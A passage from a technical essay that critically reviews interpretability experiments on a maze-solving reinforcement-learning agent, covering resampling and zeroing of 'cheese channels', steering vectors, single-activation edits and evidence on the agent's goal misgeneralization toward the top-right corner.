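where $c$ is the cheese's position in the image, $f(c)$ gives the eleven cheese channels, $g(o)$ gives the other 117, and $G$ is the rest of the network. Two mazes with the cheese in the same place have the same $c$. If the hypothesis is exactly right, copying the eleven channels from one maze to the other therefore changes nothing, however different the walls are.

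Turner and colleagues ran the network once on a source maze and stored the values of the eleven channels. They then placed the mouse on each free square of the target maze and overwrote the channels with the stored values each time. In one condition, the source maze had its cheese in the same place as the target maze, and in the other, it was a random maze. The stored values come from a single run, so the overwritten channels also stop responding to the mouse's movements.

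At the decision square, the results fit the hypothesis well. Mini and colleagues found that the most probable action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was elsewhere in the source, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The difference is 29 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 21 to 37 if one treats the two sets as independent.

The 40% is more useful when compared with how often the action changes when the experimenter moves the real cheese, much as Hilton and colleagues compared their edited CoinRun agent with an agent facing invisible buzzsaws. It isn't a success rate at redirecting the mouse. At some decision squares, the unedited agent already prefers the corner to the cheese, so moving the cheese may change nothing. At others, the real cheese and the false peak may be down the same path. If moving the real cheese changed the action in 45% of mazes, the eleven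 channels would account for nearly all of the agent's response to the cheese's position, but if the figure were 80%, they would account for about half.

A changed action also needn't be a step towards the false peak. In Mini and colleagues' examples, the mouse went to the false position when that position was near the top-right corner. When the false position was in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top-right corner instead. This fits the hypothesis, since the unedited agent often ignores cheese far from the corner, but the mouse would also go to the corner if the edit had merely deleted the cheese. The best evidence that the channels encode a position therefore comes from cases where the mouse goes to a false position near the corner but not at it. The 40% figure doesn't separate these cases from the rest.

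Turner and colleagues describe channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter on the post asked why it wasn't simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that attracts the agent to a target that follows the cheese. Resampling can't settle which description is right, because under both, moving the peak should move the mouse. The narrower reading, that the channels carry a position which later layers use, is enough to explain the result.

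### Average changes over the whole maze

Mini and colleagues also measured how much the action probabilities changed at all free squares, and not only at the decision square. At each square they used the total-variation distance,

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\tilde\pi(a \mid o) - \pi(a \mid o)\right|$$

and they averaged it over the free squares of 30 mazes. As a control, they did the same with eleven randomly chosen channels from the remaining 117.

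| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

These averages are small partly because most squares in a maze are in corridors, where the sensible move doesn't depend on the cheese. Suppose an edit changes the probabilities at a fork from 90% left and 10% up to 10% left and 90% up. This would send most runs down a different path, but if the maze has 100 free squares and nothing else changes, the average change is only 0.8%. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish a few pivotal changes from many trivial ones.

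The table shows an effect of the cheese's position only for the cheese channels. Moving the cheese raised the average change from 0.88% to 1.26% for these channels and slightly lowered it for the random ones. This makes it less likely that every channel in the layer tracks the cheese, which was plausible because cheese was the only source of reward in training.

It doesn't rule out a moderate number of other cheese channels, though. If ten of the other 117 channels tracked the cheese, a single random draw of eleven would miss all ten about 36% of the time. Mini and colleagues believe the network has other ways of finding the cheese, because placing real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit to the eleven channels did.

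The effect of cheese location is also smaller on average than in the post's examples. In one maze that Turner and colleagues illustrate, resampling produced a change of 0.2% when the source maze had the cheese in the same place and 1.3% when the cheese was elsewhere, a ratio of more than six. Over 30 mazes, the ratio is only 1.4. They note that another resampling of the illustrated maze gave a higher figure than 0.2%, so the result also varies with the source maze.

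### Changes that remain when the cheese matches

Resampling the eleven channels from a maze with the cheese in the same position changed the action probabilities by 0.88%, compared with 0.60% for random channels. If the eleven channels depended only on the cheese's position, this resampling would have had no effect. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the results are "somewhat weaker than expected" if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suggest that their selection may have favoured channels that strongly affect the action probabilities.

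There is a little evidence for this. Turner and colleagues resampled channel 55 alone and compared it with channel 52, which they picked at random:

| Channel resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55 | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| 52 | 0.06% | 0.06% |

Even with matching cheese, channel 55 had three times the effect of channel 52. One random channel is a very small control group, but the difference is in the direction that Mini and colleagues suggest.

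However, greater influence can't be the whole explanation. If channel 55 held only the cheese's position, its values would be identical in the two mazes, and later layers would have no difference to amplify. Influence can explain why a difference has a large effect on the actions, but something other than the cheese must create that difference. Likely candidates are the walls near the cheese, the colour of the maze and the position of the mouse. The strict hypothesis is therefore false, but how inaccurate it is remains an open question.

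At the decision square, resampling the channels from a maze with the cheese in the same place had 28% as large an effect as resampling from a maze with the cheese elsewhere. Over all squares, it had 70% as large an effect. These percentages aren't exact shares of the effect due to information other than the cheese's position, because the effects of different kinds of information needn't add up. But they suggest that the channels affect the choice at the decision square mainly through the cheese's position, as Mini and colleagues claim, and that this isn't true at a typical square. The decision square matters more for understanding how the agent chooses between the cheese and the corner.

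The same comparison is relevant to zero ablation, which removes the peak in channel 55 but also raises the background by 0.2. Turner and colleagues suspect that the channel's negative values are "random garbage" with little effect on behaviour, and they cite the weak effect of resampling with matching cheese as evidence. If they are right, the rise is probably harmless. But resampling channel 55 with matching cheese had 58% of the effect of resampling it with the cheese in a random place. Some of this effect may come from differences in the height or shape of the peak, and some from the background. A uniform rise is also a different kind of change from scattered differences between mazes. So part of the subtle effect of zeroing could still have come from the background rather than the missing peak.

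Some of the remaining effect may also come from a mismatch between the copied channels and the others. After the edit, eleven channels reflect the walls of the source maze and the other 117 reflect the walls of the target maze, a combination that no real maze produces. Resampling the random channels gives a rough estimate of the effect of such a mismatch, since it changed the probabilities by 0.54% to 0.60% regardless of the cheese. But if the cheese channels influence the actions more than the random ones do, a mismatch in them should have a larger effect than this estimate. A fairer control would use channels that don't track the cheese but affect the actions about as strongly.

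Activation patching could avoid most of this problem if the activations for the eleven channels came from the same maze, with the mouse on the same square and only the cheese moved. Any change in behaviour would then have to come from information about the cheese. A second test could keep the cheese in place and change one distant wall, which would show directly whether the channels also carry wall information that later layers use.

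### One source maze or eleven

How bad the mismatch was depends on how many mazes supplied the replacement activations, which the published accounts describe inconsistently. The main text of Mini and colleagues' paper describes a single source, "maze B", for all of them. The second step of the procedure in the appendix, however, begins "For each channel" and then includes an instruction to generate another maze. Taken literally, this step would draw the replacement activations for the eleven channels from eleven different mazes.

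If the eleven cheese channels came from eleven different mazes with matching cheese positions, the wall information would be inconsistent even among those channels, but they would all encode the same cheese position. If the cheese were placed randomly in each maze, the cheese positions would conflict too. Channel 55 might peak in the bottom left and channel 88 in the top right, and the network would receive up to eleven contradictory positions. The 1.26% would then measure the agent's response to a mixture of conflicting positions rather than to cheese that had moved. This could make the figure too high, if the contradictions disrupt later layers, or too low, if weak peaks in different places fail to attract the mouse anywhere.

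The single-source reading is more likely, because Turner and colleagues' post gives the same four averages as the paper and describes one alternative maze whose values replace all eleven channels together. Repeating the experiment with the team's released code should settle the question. This doubt applies less to the 40% and 11% figures at the decision square, which appear in the main text next to the description of a single source maze.

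### Zeroing channels that are never near zero

Zeroing is a more serious problem later in the same network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) studies the last convolutional layer, where many channels respond to the direction of the next step rather than to a place in the maze. For example, the total activation of channel 121 tends to be high when the path to the cheese leads up, but much more reliably when the cheese is in the top-right corner, as in training. When the cheese is elsewhere, such channels often indicate the way to that corner instead.

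The post compares two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the mouse has to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. It selects the 16 channels that seem most important for this difference and sets them all to zero. This changes the arrow map a great deal, but the mouse would still go to the cheese. The post concludes that the network spreads the information over many other channels.

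But a footnote to the post undermines the test. Channels such as 121 are often near zero in ordinary play, but channel 7 in this layer (unrelated to channel 7 among the cheese channels) ranges from about 20 to 55. Zeroing it has the same flaw as zeroing the made-up unit that runs from 4 to 6, so the changes in the arrow map could come from the lost information or from the unnatural value.

A different experiment in the same post is more convincing. It changes only the values of channel 121 and runs the agent through 1,000 15-by-15 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The unedited agent found the cheese in 40% of them and the edited agent in 52%. General damage to the network could easily lower the success rate, but is unlikely to raise it by 12 percentage points.

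## Adding and subtracting steering vectors in the maze agent

Adding or subtracting a steering vector keeps the original activations, unlike zeroing or resampling, so the mouse can still respond to the walls and its own position. Mini and colleagues built two steering vectors for the maze agent, at the layer that contains the eleven cheese channels. Subtracting the first makes the mouse ignore the cheese in most mazes, and adding the second draws it into the top-right corner. Adding the first or subtracting the second has almost no effect, which surprised the team.

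### The cheese vector

Let $h_c(s)$ be the layer's 32,768 activations when the mouse is on square $s$ of a maze with cheese, and $h_\varnothing(s)$ the activations for the same maze without cheese. With $s_0$ as the start square, the cheese vector is

$$v = h_c(s_0) - h_\varnothing(s_0)$$

The experimenters compute $v$ once per maze and then apply it at every step, wherever the mouse is:

$$\tilde h(s) = h_c(s) + \alpha v$$

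Setting $\alpha = -1$ subtracts the vector and $\alpha = +1$ adds it. Mini and colleagues found that tuning $\alpha$ made no appreciable difference. In a follow-up post from March 2023, Turner explains that the team chose the layer by subtracting the vector at every available layer and keeping the one that looked interesting, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere in the network.

At the start square, subtraction gives $h_c(s_0) - v = h_\varnothing(s_0)$, exactly the unmodified activations for the maze without cheese. All later layers receive the image only through this layer, so the action probabilities also match exactly. This would be true of any network, so it isn't evidence about what this one has learned.

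There is no such guarantee at other squares. If $d(s) = h_c(s) - h_\varnothing(s)$ is the difference that the cheese makes when the mouse is on square $s$, then subtraction gives

$$\tilde h(s) = h_\varnothing(s) + \big[d(s) - d(s_0)\big]$$

The bracketed error term is zero if the cheese changes the activations in the same way wherever the mouse stands. Otherwise, the edited activations may not match those for any real maze. Suppose the cheese raises an activation in channel 55 from −0.2 to 0.6 when the mouse is at the start, but only from −0.2 to 0.3 when the mouse is beside the cheese. Subtracting the 0.8 difference measured at the start from the second case leaves −0.5, well below the normal value of −0.2 for an empty square.

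Because each activation depends on only a patch of the image, this error can appear only where that patch contains both the cheese and either the mouse or the start square. Cheese in the middle of the image can affect a block of 10 by 10 cells, which is about 16 maze squares across. If the cheese is farther than that from both the mouse and the start square, horizontally or vertically, the error is zero and subtraction again restores the natural activations. Only large mazes have room for this, so in smaller ones the size of the error has to be measured.

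A commenter on Mini and colleagues' post pointed out that subtraction at the input layer would erase the cheese from the picture. The commenter expected subtraction to keep working in layers that still decode the image and to stop working where planning begins. If that's right, the success of subtraction halfway through the network suggests that this layer still mostly represents the picture.

### Results over 100 mazes

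Mini and colleagues measured the agent's probability of taking the first step towards the cheese at the decision square. Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of heading for the top-right corner rose substantially, while the probabilities of other actions, such as standing still or turning back, hardly changed. The edit noticeably raised the probability of heading for the cheese in only one maze, by 0.005.

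This effect is large compared with that of resampling the eleven cheese channels, which changed the most probable action in 40% of mazes. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a larger effect is plausible because the vector covers all 128 channels and can remove traces of the cheese from those that the visual search missed.

As with the invisible buzzsaws in CoinRun, the 0.03 should be compared with a baseline, in this case the probability of the same step when the experimenters delete the cheese from the image. If that probability were 0.20, the edit would be pushing the mouse away from that path as well as hiding the cheese. Mini and colleagues compared the two conditions by looking at arrow maps of individual mazes, which can't show whether this happens across the set of 100.

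Adding the vector changed the probabilities little. This can't be only because they were already near their maximum, since half of the mazes started with a probability of 0.81 or less.

### The top-right vector

The unedited mouse sometimes ignores the cheese but doesn't reach the top-right corner either. In the maze that the game generates from seed 0 (the seed is the number that determines the layout), it settles in a dead end well below the corner. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse goes to the top right more readily when the highest reachable square there is closer to the actual corner of the image. Turner turned this observation into a second vector. He opened a path to the corner in a copy of the maze, left the cheese and the mouse where they were, and took the difference:

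$$w = h_{\text{path}}(s_0) - h_{\text{original}}(s_0)$$

The main text of Mini and colleagues' paper reverses this subtraction, and its formula also removes the cheese from one of the two mazes. Turner's post and the paper's appendix both give the order above, so the main-text formula is probably a mistake. The order matters for anyone repeating the experiment, because reversing the sign turns the edit that works into the one that doesn't.

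Adding $w$ in seed 0 sends the mouse all the way to the corner. The arrows change mostly in the upper right of the maze. The edit usually has less effect in small mazes, and it has no effect in seed 1, which is only 3 by 3 squares.

The vector from seed 0 also works in seed 2, although the walls are different. In seed 28, it makes the mouse go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. When Turner added the vector from the tiny seed 1 to the much larger seed 60, the mouse went to the middle of the maze, which he describes as strange. The game pads small mazes with walls on all sides, so the top-right square of a 3-by-3 maze is near the centre of the image. This would explain the result if the vector marks a place in the image where a path is open.

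Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a priority for going to the top-right corner and that the vector raises it. A commenter on Turner's post proposed instead that the vector changes what the network perceives, making it respond as if there were a path to the corner. The result in seed 60, though only a single example, favours the commenter's view, because a higher priority for the corner should not send the mouse to the centre.

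The team also added the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector. The mouse then ignored the cheese and went to the corner, as if the two effects had added up. This is a fairly easy test of whether the vectors can be combined, since both edits favour the corner at a fork. Two edits that pull in opposite directions would be a harder test, but that would require adding the cheese vector or subtracting the top-right vector, and those edits have little effect even alone.

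### Why only one direction works

Turner says he can't explain why the reverse edits fail. Part of the reason may be that the successful edits move the network towards one of its two natural states, while the reverse edits move it away from both.

At the start square, subtracting the cheese vector gives the activations for the same maze without cheese, and adding the top-right vector gives the activations for the same maze with a path to the corner. The network produces both sets of activations naturally. Adding the cheese vector gives $2h_c(s_0) - h_\varnothing(s_0)$, which overshoots the activations for the maze with cheese by the full difference that the cheese makes. Subtracting the top-right vector also overshoots, because it subtracts the effect of a path from the activations for a maze that doesn't have one.

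The comparison is easier on the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use for ablations, where +1 is the current natural state and −1 is the state for the contrasting input. The positions in the table are exact only at the start square of the maze the vector came from.

| Edit | Position on the scale | Reported effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract the cheese vector | −1 | the mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
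| Add the cheese vector | +3 | little change |
| Add half the top-right vector | 0 | minor change in seed 0 |
| Add the top-right vector | −1 | strong attraction to the corner in seed 0 |
| Subtract the top-right vector | +3 | almost no change |
| Add 5 times the top-right vector | −9 | the mouse goes up in the rightmost column of seed 0 |
| Add 20 times the top-right vector | −39 | the policy breaks down, and the mouse tends to go down or left |

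A simple threshold would be enough to produce the asymmetry. Suppose a later unit turns on when channel 55 exceeds 0.3 and draws the mouse to the cheese. Subtraction lowers the peak from 0.6 to −0.2 and turns the unit off. Addition raises the peak to 1.4, but this has no effect because the unit was already on.

If this explanation is right and the effect depends on the starting state, adding the cheese vector in a maze without cheese should attract the mouse to the empty square, and subtracting the top-right vector in a maze with a path to the corner should make the mouse stop short. The algebra guarantees the natural result at the start square, so a test would have to use the other squares.

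The explanation can't be complete, because states outside the natural range sometimes have an effect. Turner found that adding the cheese vector makes Langosco and colleagues' 6×6 agent seek cheese more in seed 0. Adding large multiples of the top-right vector also leaves the 5×5 agent's behaviour fairly sensible, until the policy breaks down at a multiple of 20. This puzzled Turner, who had expected states so far from the usual ones to disrupt the network's computations.

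*Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a more general reason for caution. Adding a scaled vector moves the activations in a straight line, which works when the concept lies on a straight line. The position of the cheese doesn't lie on one, since averaging a map that peaks on the left with one that peaks on the right gives two half-height peaks rather than one in the middle. The presence or absence of cheese at a single square fits a straight line better, but only between the two natural states.

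### Testing the cheese vector against alternatives

The team worried that subtracting the cheese vector might make the mouse less likely to go to the cheese merely by disturbing the network. To test this, they replaced the vector with random numbers of similar size, and the policy became incoherent. So not every disturbance of that size makes the mouse skip the cheese and walk competently to the corner.

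That is a weak requirement, since random numbers differ from the cheese vector in several ways. The cheese vector is exactly zero in every cell that the cheese can't affect. In each channel, at most 100 of the 256 cells can be nonzero for cheese in the middle of the image, and at most 25 for cheese in the top-left corner. The random numbers presumably changed every cell, including those that describe distant walls, so it isn't surprising that the mouse could no longer find its way. If they were as large as the cheese vector's nonzero entries, the random vector was 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the cheese vector. A stricter control would shuffle the cheese vector's values among the channels within each cell, which would keep the size and location of the disturbance but change its pattern.

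A cheese vector from another maze is a more informative control because it has the structure of a real one. The team reports that such vectors usually fail when the cheese is in a different location in the two mazes. For example, subtracting the vector from seed 0 had no effect in seed 3. This is evidence against the idea that subtraction lowers a general drive to find cheese, since that effect should not depend on where the cheese is. It also shows that subtracting a structured vector doesn't always send the mouse to the corner.

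Seed 3 is a poor maze for detecting an effect, though. It is small, so most of its image is padding, and the agent is harder to redirect in small mazes. A large maze with the cheese in a different place would be a better test.

The vector transfers between mazes when the cheese is in the same place. Subtracting the vector computed from seed 0 makes the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795, which has different walls and colours. The vector often still works when the cheese is up to two squares away in each direction. Each cell of the layer covers about 1.6 maze squares, so a shift of two squares is little more than one cell. Because the vector transfers, it probably doesn't work by disrupting the representation of one particular set of walls.

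The comparison with a maze that has no cheese is the most direct check. In seeds 0 and 12, the arrow maps after subtraction are practically the same as those for the maze without cheese, but in seed 7 they differ. The error term $d(s) - d(s_0)$ could cause such a difference, because the mouse's position may change how the cheese affects the activations. Measuring the error at each square of seed 7 would show whether the arrows differ most where the error is largest.

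Turner also tried the method on the fourteen agents trained with other cheese regions. Before looking at the results, he gave an 80% probability that it would clearly work on at least seven of them. It worked on every agent that goes out of its way for cheese, although the 2×2 agent was borderline because it rarely does so. The 1×1 agent was trained with the cheese always on the same corner square. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that a policy trained this way learns to go to the corner, not to the cheese. This agent isn't really another success, because it has no cheese-seeking for the vector to remove.

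### Hidden cheese, a lost goal or a lucky disturbance

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that subtracting the vector removes a general goal of finding cheese. The team started with roughly this idea and gave it up partly because adding the vector didn't increase cheese-seeking. That result is weak evidence, since addition takes the network outside its natural range, where even a real motivation might have no further effect. The dependence on location is better evidence, because a general goal should not disappear in one part of the image and remain in another.

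Subtraction could also disturb the network in a way that happens to favour the corner. This is a serious possibility because the agent tends to go there anyway. Trim and Grayston found that a maze agent of this kind consistently moved towards the top right even without an explicit goal. An edit that damaged only the processing of cheese would therefore look purposeful, since the mouse would still walk competently to the corner. But the random numbers show that general damage doesn't have this result, and the transfer between mazes shows that the effect depends on where the cheese is. Subtraction could still be disturbing only the processing of cheese at a particular place, which is hard to distinguish from hiding the cheese.

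The evidence is best summarized by saying that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one place. This explains why the vector transfers between mazes with cheese in similar positions and why the mouse then heads for the corner. Mini and colleagues call this an important approximation but "not the whole story", because of mazes like seed 7. Another exception is the agent trained with cheese in the top-right 14×14 squares, which weakly avoids the cheese in seed 0 after subtraction. Turner suggests that a smaller coefficient might suit this agent better. An agent that couldn't detect the cheese would have no reason to avoid it, so the subtraction might be overshooting the no-cheese state, as in the example where channel 55 fell to −0.5.

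As with channel 55, the experiments can't separate a change in motivation from a change in where the network registers cheese, because the agent's only known use for the cheese's position is to go there. An agent that sometimes had to avoid the cheese would be more informative, because hiding the cheese from the network should stop both approach and avoidance, while removing the desire for it should stop only approach.

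### The corner tendency in the last convolutional layer

The cheese vector experiments do not explain why the agent is attracted to the corner. Betley's 2023 study, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, looks for the cause in the direction channels of the last convolutional layer, such as channel 121 for "up".

Betley first looked at decision squares in full-size mazes where the total activation of channel 121 was above 30. When the cheese was in the training corner, it was nearly always up, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of cases but usually didn't find the cheese. Channel 73 showed the same pattern for going right. When its activation was high and the cheese was outside the training corner, the mouse went right in 98% of cases, but the cheese was that way in only 33%. In most of the other cases,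 the training corner was that way.

These figures are only correlations. The edit that raised the success rate from 40% to 52% tested the channel's effect directly, by setting channel 121 to zero throughout whole episodes. Betley had predicted the improvement, because a signal to go up should usually be harmful when the cheese is in the bottom-right corner. The mazes were smaller than full size because the unedited agent almost never finds cheese in that corner of a full-size maze. The results break down as follows:

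| | Unedited agent found the cheese | Unedited agent missed the cheese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edited agent found the cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Edited agent missed the cheese | 3.5% | 42.2% |

The four figures add up to 98%, so there is a small error or omission. Even so, the edit turned failure into success in about 157 of the 1,000 mazes and success into failure in about 35. Random variation between episodes alone would produce roughly equal numbers of each.

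Zero is also a reasonable replacement value here because it is close to the channel's ordinary state when up is the wrong way. In eight variants of one maze, the channel's total was above 35 in the two where the path led up, and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the others. Zeroing it may still produce an unnatural combination of channel values, because several other channels also seem to signal "up" and Betley left those unchanged. Those channels may also be why the edited agent still missed the cheese in 42% of the mazes where the unedited agent had missed it.

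The result suggests that the top-right tendency comes at least partly from channels for "up" and "right" that often follow the path to the corner when the cheese is far from the corner. The edit also made the mouse better at finding cheese, which is a counterexample to the idea that disturbing this network generally favours the corner. Betley guesses that the agent first learned to go to the corner, then to the cheese, and never fully lost the first habit.

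But channel 121 might be a signal to go up rather than a representation of the top-right corner as a goal. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these, because weakening any tendency to go up would help when the cheese is at the bottom right. Putting the cheese in the top-left corner would separate them. Zeroing the channel should still help if it mainly attracts the mouse to the top-right corner, but if it is only a signal to go up, zeroing it should make the mouse miss cheese it would otherwise have found.

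## Redirecting the maze agent by setting one activation

Subtracting the cheese vector makes the mouse act as if the cheese were not there, but a much smaller edit can make it walk to a square with no cheese. Mini and colleagues set one cell of channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times the channel's usual value at the cheese, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the corresponding location in the maze, even when there was cheese elsewhere.

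This shows that channel 55 can redirect the agent. It is harder to tell whether the channel normally directs the agent, because an activation of 5.5 is far above the channel's usual values.

### From a channel cell to a maze square

The edit is a form of clamping, since the experimenters choose the activation's value. The team first called such edits patches, but Mini and colleagues later preferred "modification" because many of the edits don't copy activations from another run.

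To choose which activation to set, the experimenters multiply a square's position on the 25-by-25 game grid by 16/25 to get its position on the 16-by-16 channel. For example, a square whose centre is 20.5 squares from the left edge of the grid maps to 13.1 on the channel, which is in the fourteenth column.

Because a channel cell is larger than a maze square, neighbouring targets can require the same edit, which can't favour one over the other. Betley notes that the maze generator always leaves open the squares where both coordinates are even. A 13-by-13 maze has 49 of these, and since the maze has no loops, exactly 48 more open squares connect them, for a total of 97. The maze covers only about 64 cells of the channel, so some neighbouring open squares share a cell.

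In a variant of the experiment, Mini and colleagues overwrote all of channel 55 with −0.2, its usual background value, except for a peak of +5.6 at the target. They report basically the same redirection. The main side effect seemed to be a slightly weaker attraction to the real cheese, presumably because the edit erased the cheese's own peak. This suggests that the redirection doesn't depend on the natural values in the rest of the channel, although they judged the result from arrow maps and give no measurements.

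In the maze from seed 0, the edit worked reliably for targets in the top half and less reliably for those in the bottom half. Mini and colleagues also applied the edits from their successful examples to other mazes of the same size, and in some of these the most probable path didn't change. When the target was far from the path to the top-right corner, the mouse tended to go to that corner instead. When a reader asked how often the method would work in the largest mazes, Turner estimated off the cuff that editing about 11 activations would work 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right.

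### Normalized path probability

To measure redirection over many mazes, Mini and colleagues used the normalized path probability. Let $s_0, \dots, s_t$ be the squares on the only shortest path from the start to the target, and $a_i$ the action that leads from $s_i$ to the next square. Then

$$P_{\text{path}}(s_t \mid \pi) = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct steps. If a path has two steps with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the chance of taking both is 0.36 and the score is $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$. Taking the root prevents long paths from scoring low just because they are long. With a probability of 0.9 at every step, the score is 0.9 whether the path has 5 steps or 50.

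The score isn't a success rate, though. Suppose the mouse is ten steps from the target and, on each square, is equally likely to take the correct step or stand still. It always reaches the target eventually, and its score is 0.5. Now suppose it takes nine of the steps with certainty but takes the other, a turn at a fork, with probability 0.001. It will hardly ever go directly to the target, but its score is still about 0.5, because $0.001^{1/10} \approx 0.5$.

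The team ran the test on the mazes from the first 100 seeds and made each open square the target in turn. They removed the cheese from these mazes to reduce variance, so the scores don't measure whether an edit can redirect the agent when cheese is present, as it had to in the first demonstrations.

| Edit at the target | Value | Multiple of channel 55's usual 0.6 | Average score in 13×13 mazes |
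| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | no published average |
| Channel 55 | +5.5 | 9.2 | 0.647 |
| Seven channels (8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89 and 113) | +2.3 | 3.8 | only plotted, between the other two edits |
| All eleven cheese channels | +1.0 | 1.7 | 0.695 |

The gain from editing all eleven channels is 0.048. Mini and colleagues describe it as slight and give no margin of error. If the twelve possible maze sizes are about equally common, only about eight of the 100 mazes would be 13 by 13. But the experimenters applied both edits to the same mazes, so differences between mazes partly cancel out. The three edits also rank in the same order in their plot across maze sizes, and all the scores fall as the mazes get larger.

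The team tuned the strength of the edits to increase redirection, choosing +5.5 by hand on the maze from seed 0. The scores therefore show roughly the most these edits can do, not the effect of a typical change in the channels.

### Why distant targets score lower

Without any edit, the mouse tends to go from the bottom left to the top right, so squares on that path already have high scores. To reach any other square, the mouse has to turn off at a fork and keep going away from the path.

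To see how much this affects the score, suppose the unedited mouse takes each correct step with probability 0.9 on the path to the corner and 0.3 off it, and an edit raises the off-path probability to 0.6 everywhere.

| Steps on the corner path | Steps off it | Unedited score | Edited score | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
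| 10 | 20 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 1.6 |

The edited score is highest for the target where the edit does nothing and lowest for the target where it helps most, so an edited score is hard to interpret without subtracting the unedited score or dividing by it. The same is true of the averages, 0.647 and 0.695. Their difference of 0.048 compares the two edits, but neither average shows how much the edit improved on the unedited agent.

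Mini and colleagues plotted edited and unedited scores against distance from the corner path, apparently using the seven-channel edit. The edited score falls from about 0.9 on the path to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away. The ratio of edited to unedited scores peaks at about 5 near the path and declines with distance, but it stays above 1, so on average the edit helps at every distance.

An edit with the same effect everywhere would make the ratio rise with distance, as in the table. Because the ratio falls instead, the real edit probably gets weaker far from the path. The peak of 5 may be misleading if the plot averages the ratios for individual squares, because a few squares with tiny unedited scores can dominate that average. For example, if the score stays at 0.50 for one square and rises from 0.05 to 0.45 for another, the average ratio is 5, although the average score rises only from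 0.275 to 0.475.

The edit might weaken with distance for at least two reasons. It leaves the rest of the network's information about the maze in place, so the tendency to go to the corner still competes with it. The unedited agent also often ignores real cheese that is far from the corner, so an edit that imitates cheese well should fail in the same places. The failures therefore fit the idea that the edit works through the agent's ordinary processing of cheese, but they are only modest support for it, because any weak attraction would also be overridden by the corner tendency. A better test would compare the edit with real cheese on each square, after dividing both by the unedited score.

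### Why real cheese works better

Mini and colleagues are probably right that the network has other ways of finding cheese, since real cheese redirected the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did. But the edits also poorly reproduce the effect of cheese on the eleven channels.

Real cheese can affect up to 100 cells in a channel, and the size and shape of its effect can vary between channels. The edit writes the same number into one cell of each channel. When two maze squares share a cell, real cheese can leave slightly different values in the surrounding cells depending on which square it is on, and a one-cell edit can't reproduce that difference.

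Activation patching could separate these explanations. The experimenters would run the network on a maze with cheese at the target, then copy the activations of all eleven channels into a run on the same maze without cheese, leaving the other 117 channels unchanged. If the patch redirected the mouse as well as real cheese does, the eleven channels would be enough and the hand-made peaks would be the problem. If it worked less well, the rest of the effect would have to come from the other channels.

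### Why the value might have to be so large

When the experimenters edit only channel 55 in a maze without cheese, the other ten cheese channels still have their no-cheese values at the target, so a large value in channel 55 may be necessary to outweigh them.

Suppose a later unit adds up the values at the target in all eleven channels with equal weights, and real cheese raises each value from −0.2 to 0.6, as it typically does in channel 55. The real weights and peaks surely differ between channels, but the totals illustrate how this could work.

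| State of the target cell | Total rise above the no-cheese level |
| --- | --- |
| Real cheese | 8.8 |
| Real cheese, with channel 55 set to zero | 8.2 |
| No cheese, with channel 55 at 0.6 | 0.8 |
| No cheese, with channel 55 at 5.5 | 5.7 |
| No cheese, with all eleven channels at 1.0 | 13.2 |

If the mouse approaches the target whenever the total rise is above 5, setting channel 55 to its usual value of 0.6 has no effect, but setting it to 5.5 makes the mouse approach. Zeroing the channel when there is real cheese makes almost no difference, which fits the subtle effect Grietzer saw. In this model, 5.5 is an unnatural value for the cell, but the total of 5.7 is within the range that real cheese can produce, and the later unit responds as it normally would.

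Even so, channel 55 normally supplies only one eleventh of the signal, and the agent finds the cheese without it, so it would be misleading to say that channel 55 directs the agent.

### How the value might mislead

The redirection could instead depend on a response that never occurs in normal play. Real cheese typically raises the cell by 0.8, while the edit raises it by 5.7, about seven times as much. A later unit might take most of its input from channel 55 and turn on only when the value exceeds 3. Ordinary cheese would never activate this unit, so the unit would play no part in the agent's usual search for cheese. The edit would activate it, which might send the mouse to the target. Inferring from the redirection how the agent normally finds cheese would then be the same error as concluding that the made-up unit whose activation runs from 4 to 6 controls left turns because zeroing it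 makes the agent turn left.

The edit is unlikely to work just by damaging the network, because damage wouldn't usually lead the mouse to a place the experimenters chose in advance. But a large value in any channel might attract the mouse by standing out from its surroundings. Setting one cell to +5.5 in a channel that doesn't track the cheese, such as channel 52, would test this. The team tried two other channels that do track the cheese, and channel 88 had a similar effect to channel 55, but the effect of channel 42 seemed limited to certain parts of the maze.

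Two other results make it more likely that the cheese channels normally help direct the mouse. Editing all eleven channels at +1.0, a value much closer to channel 55's usual peak, redirected the mouse slightly better than editing one channel at +5.5. Resampling, which inserts only values that the network produces on real mazes, also changed the agent's choice at the decision square far more often when those values came from mazes with the cheese in a different place. Both results come from changing all eleven channels together, so they do not show how much channel 55 contributes on its own.

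### Raising the value step by step

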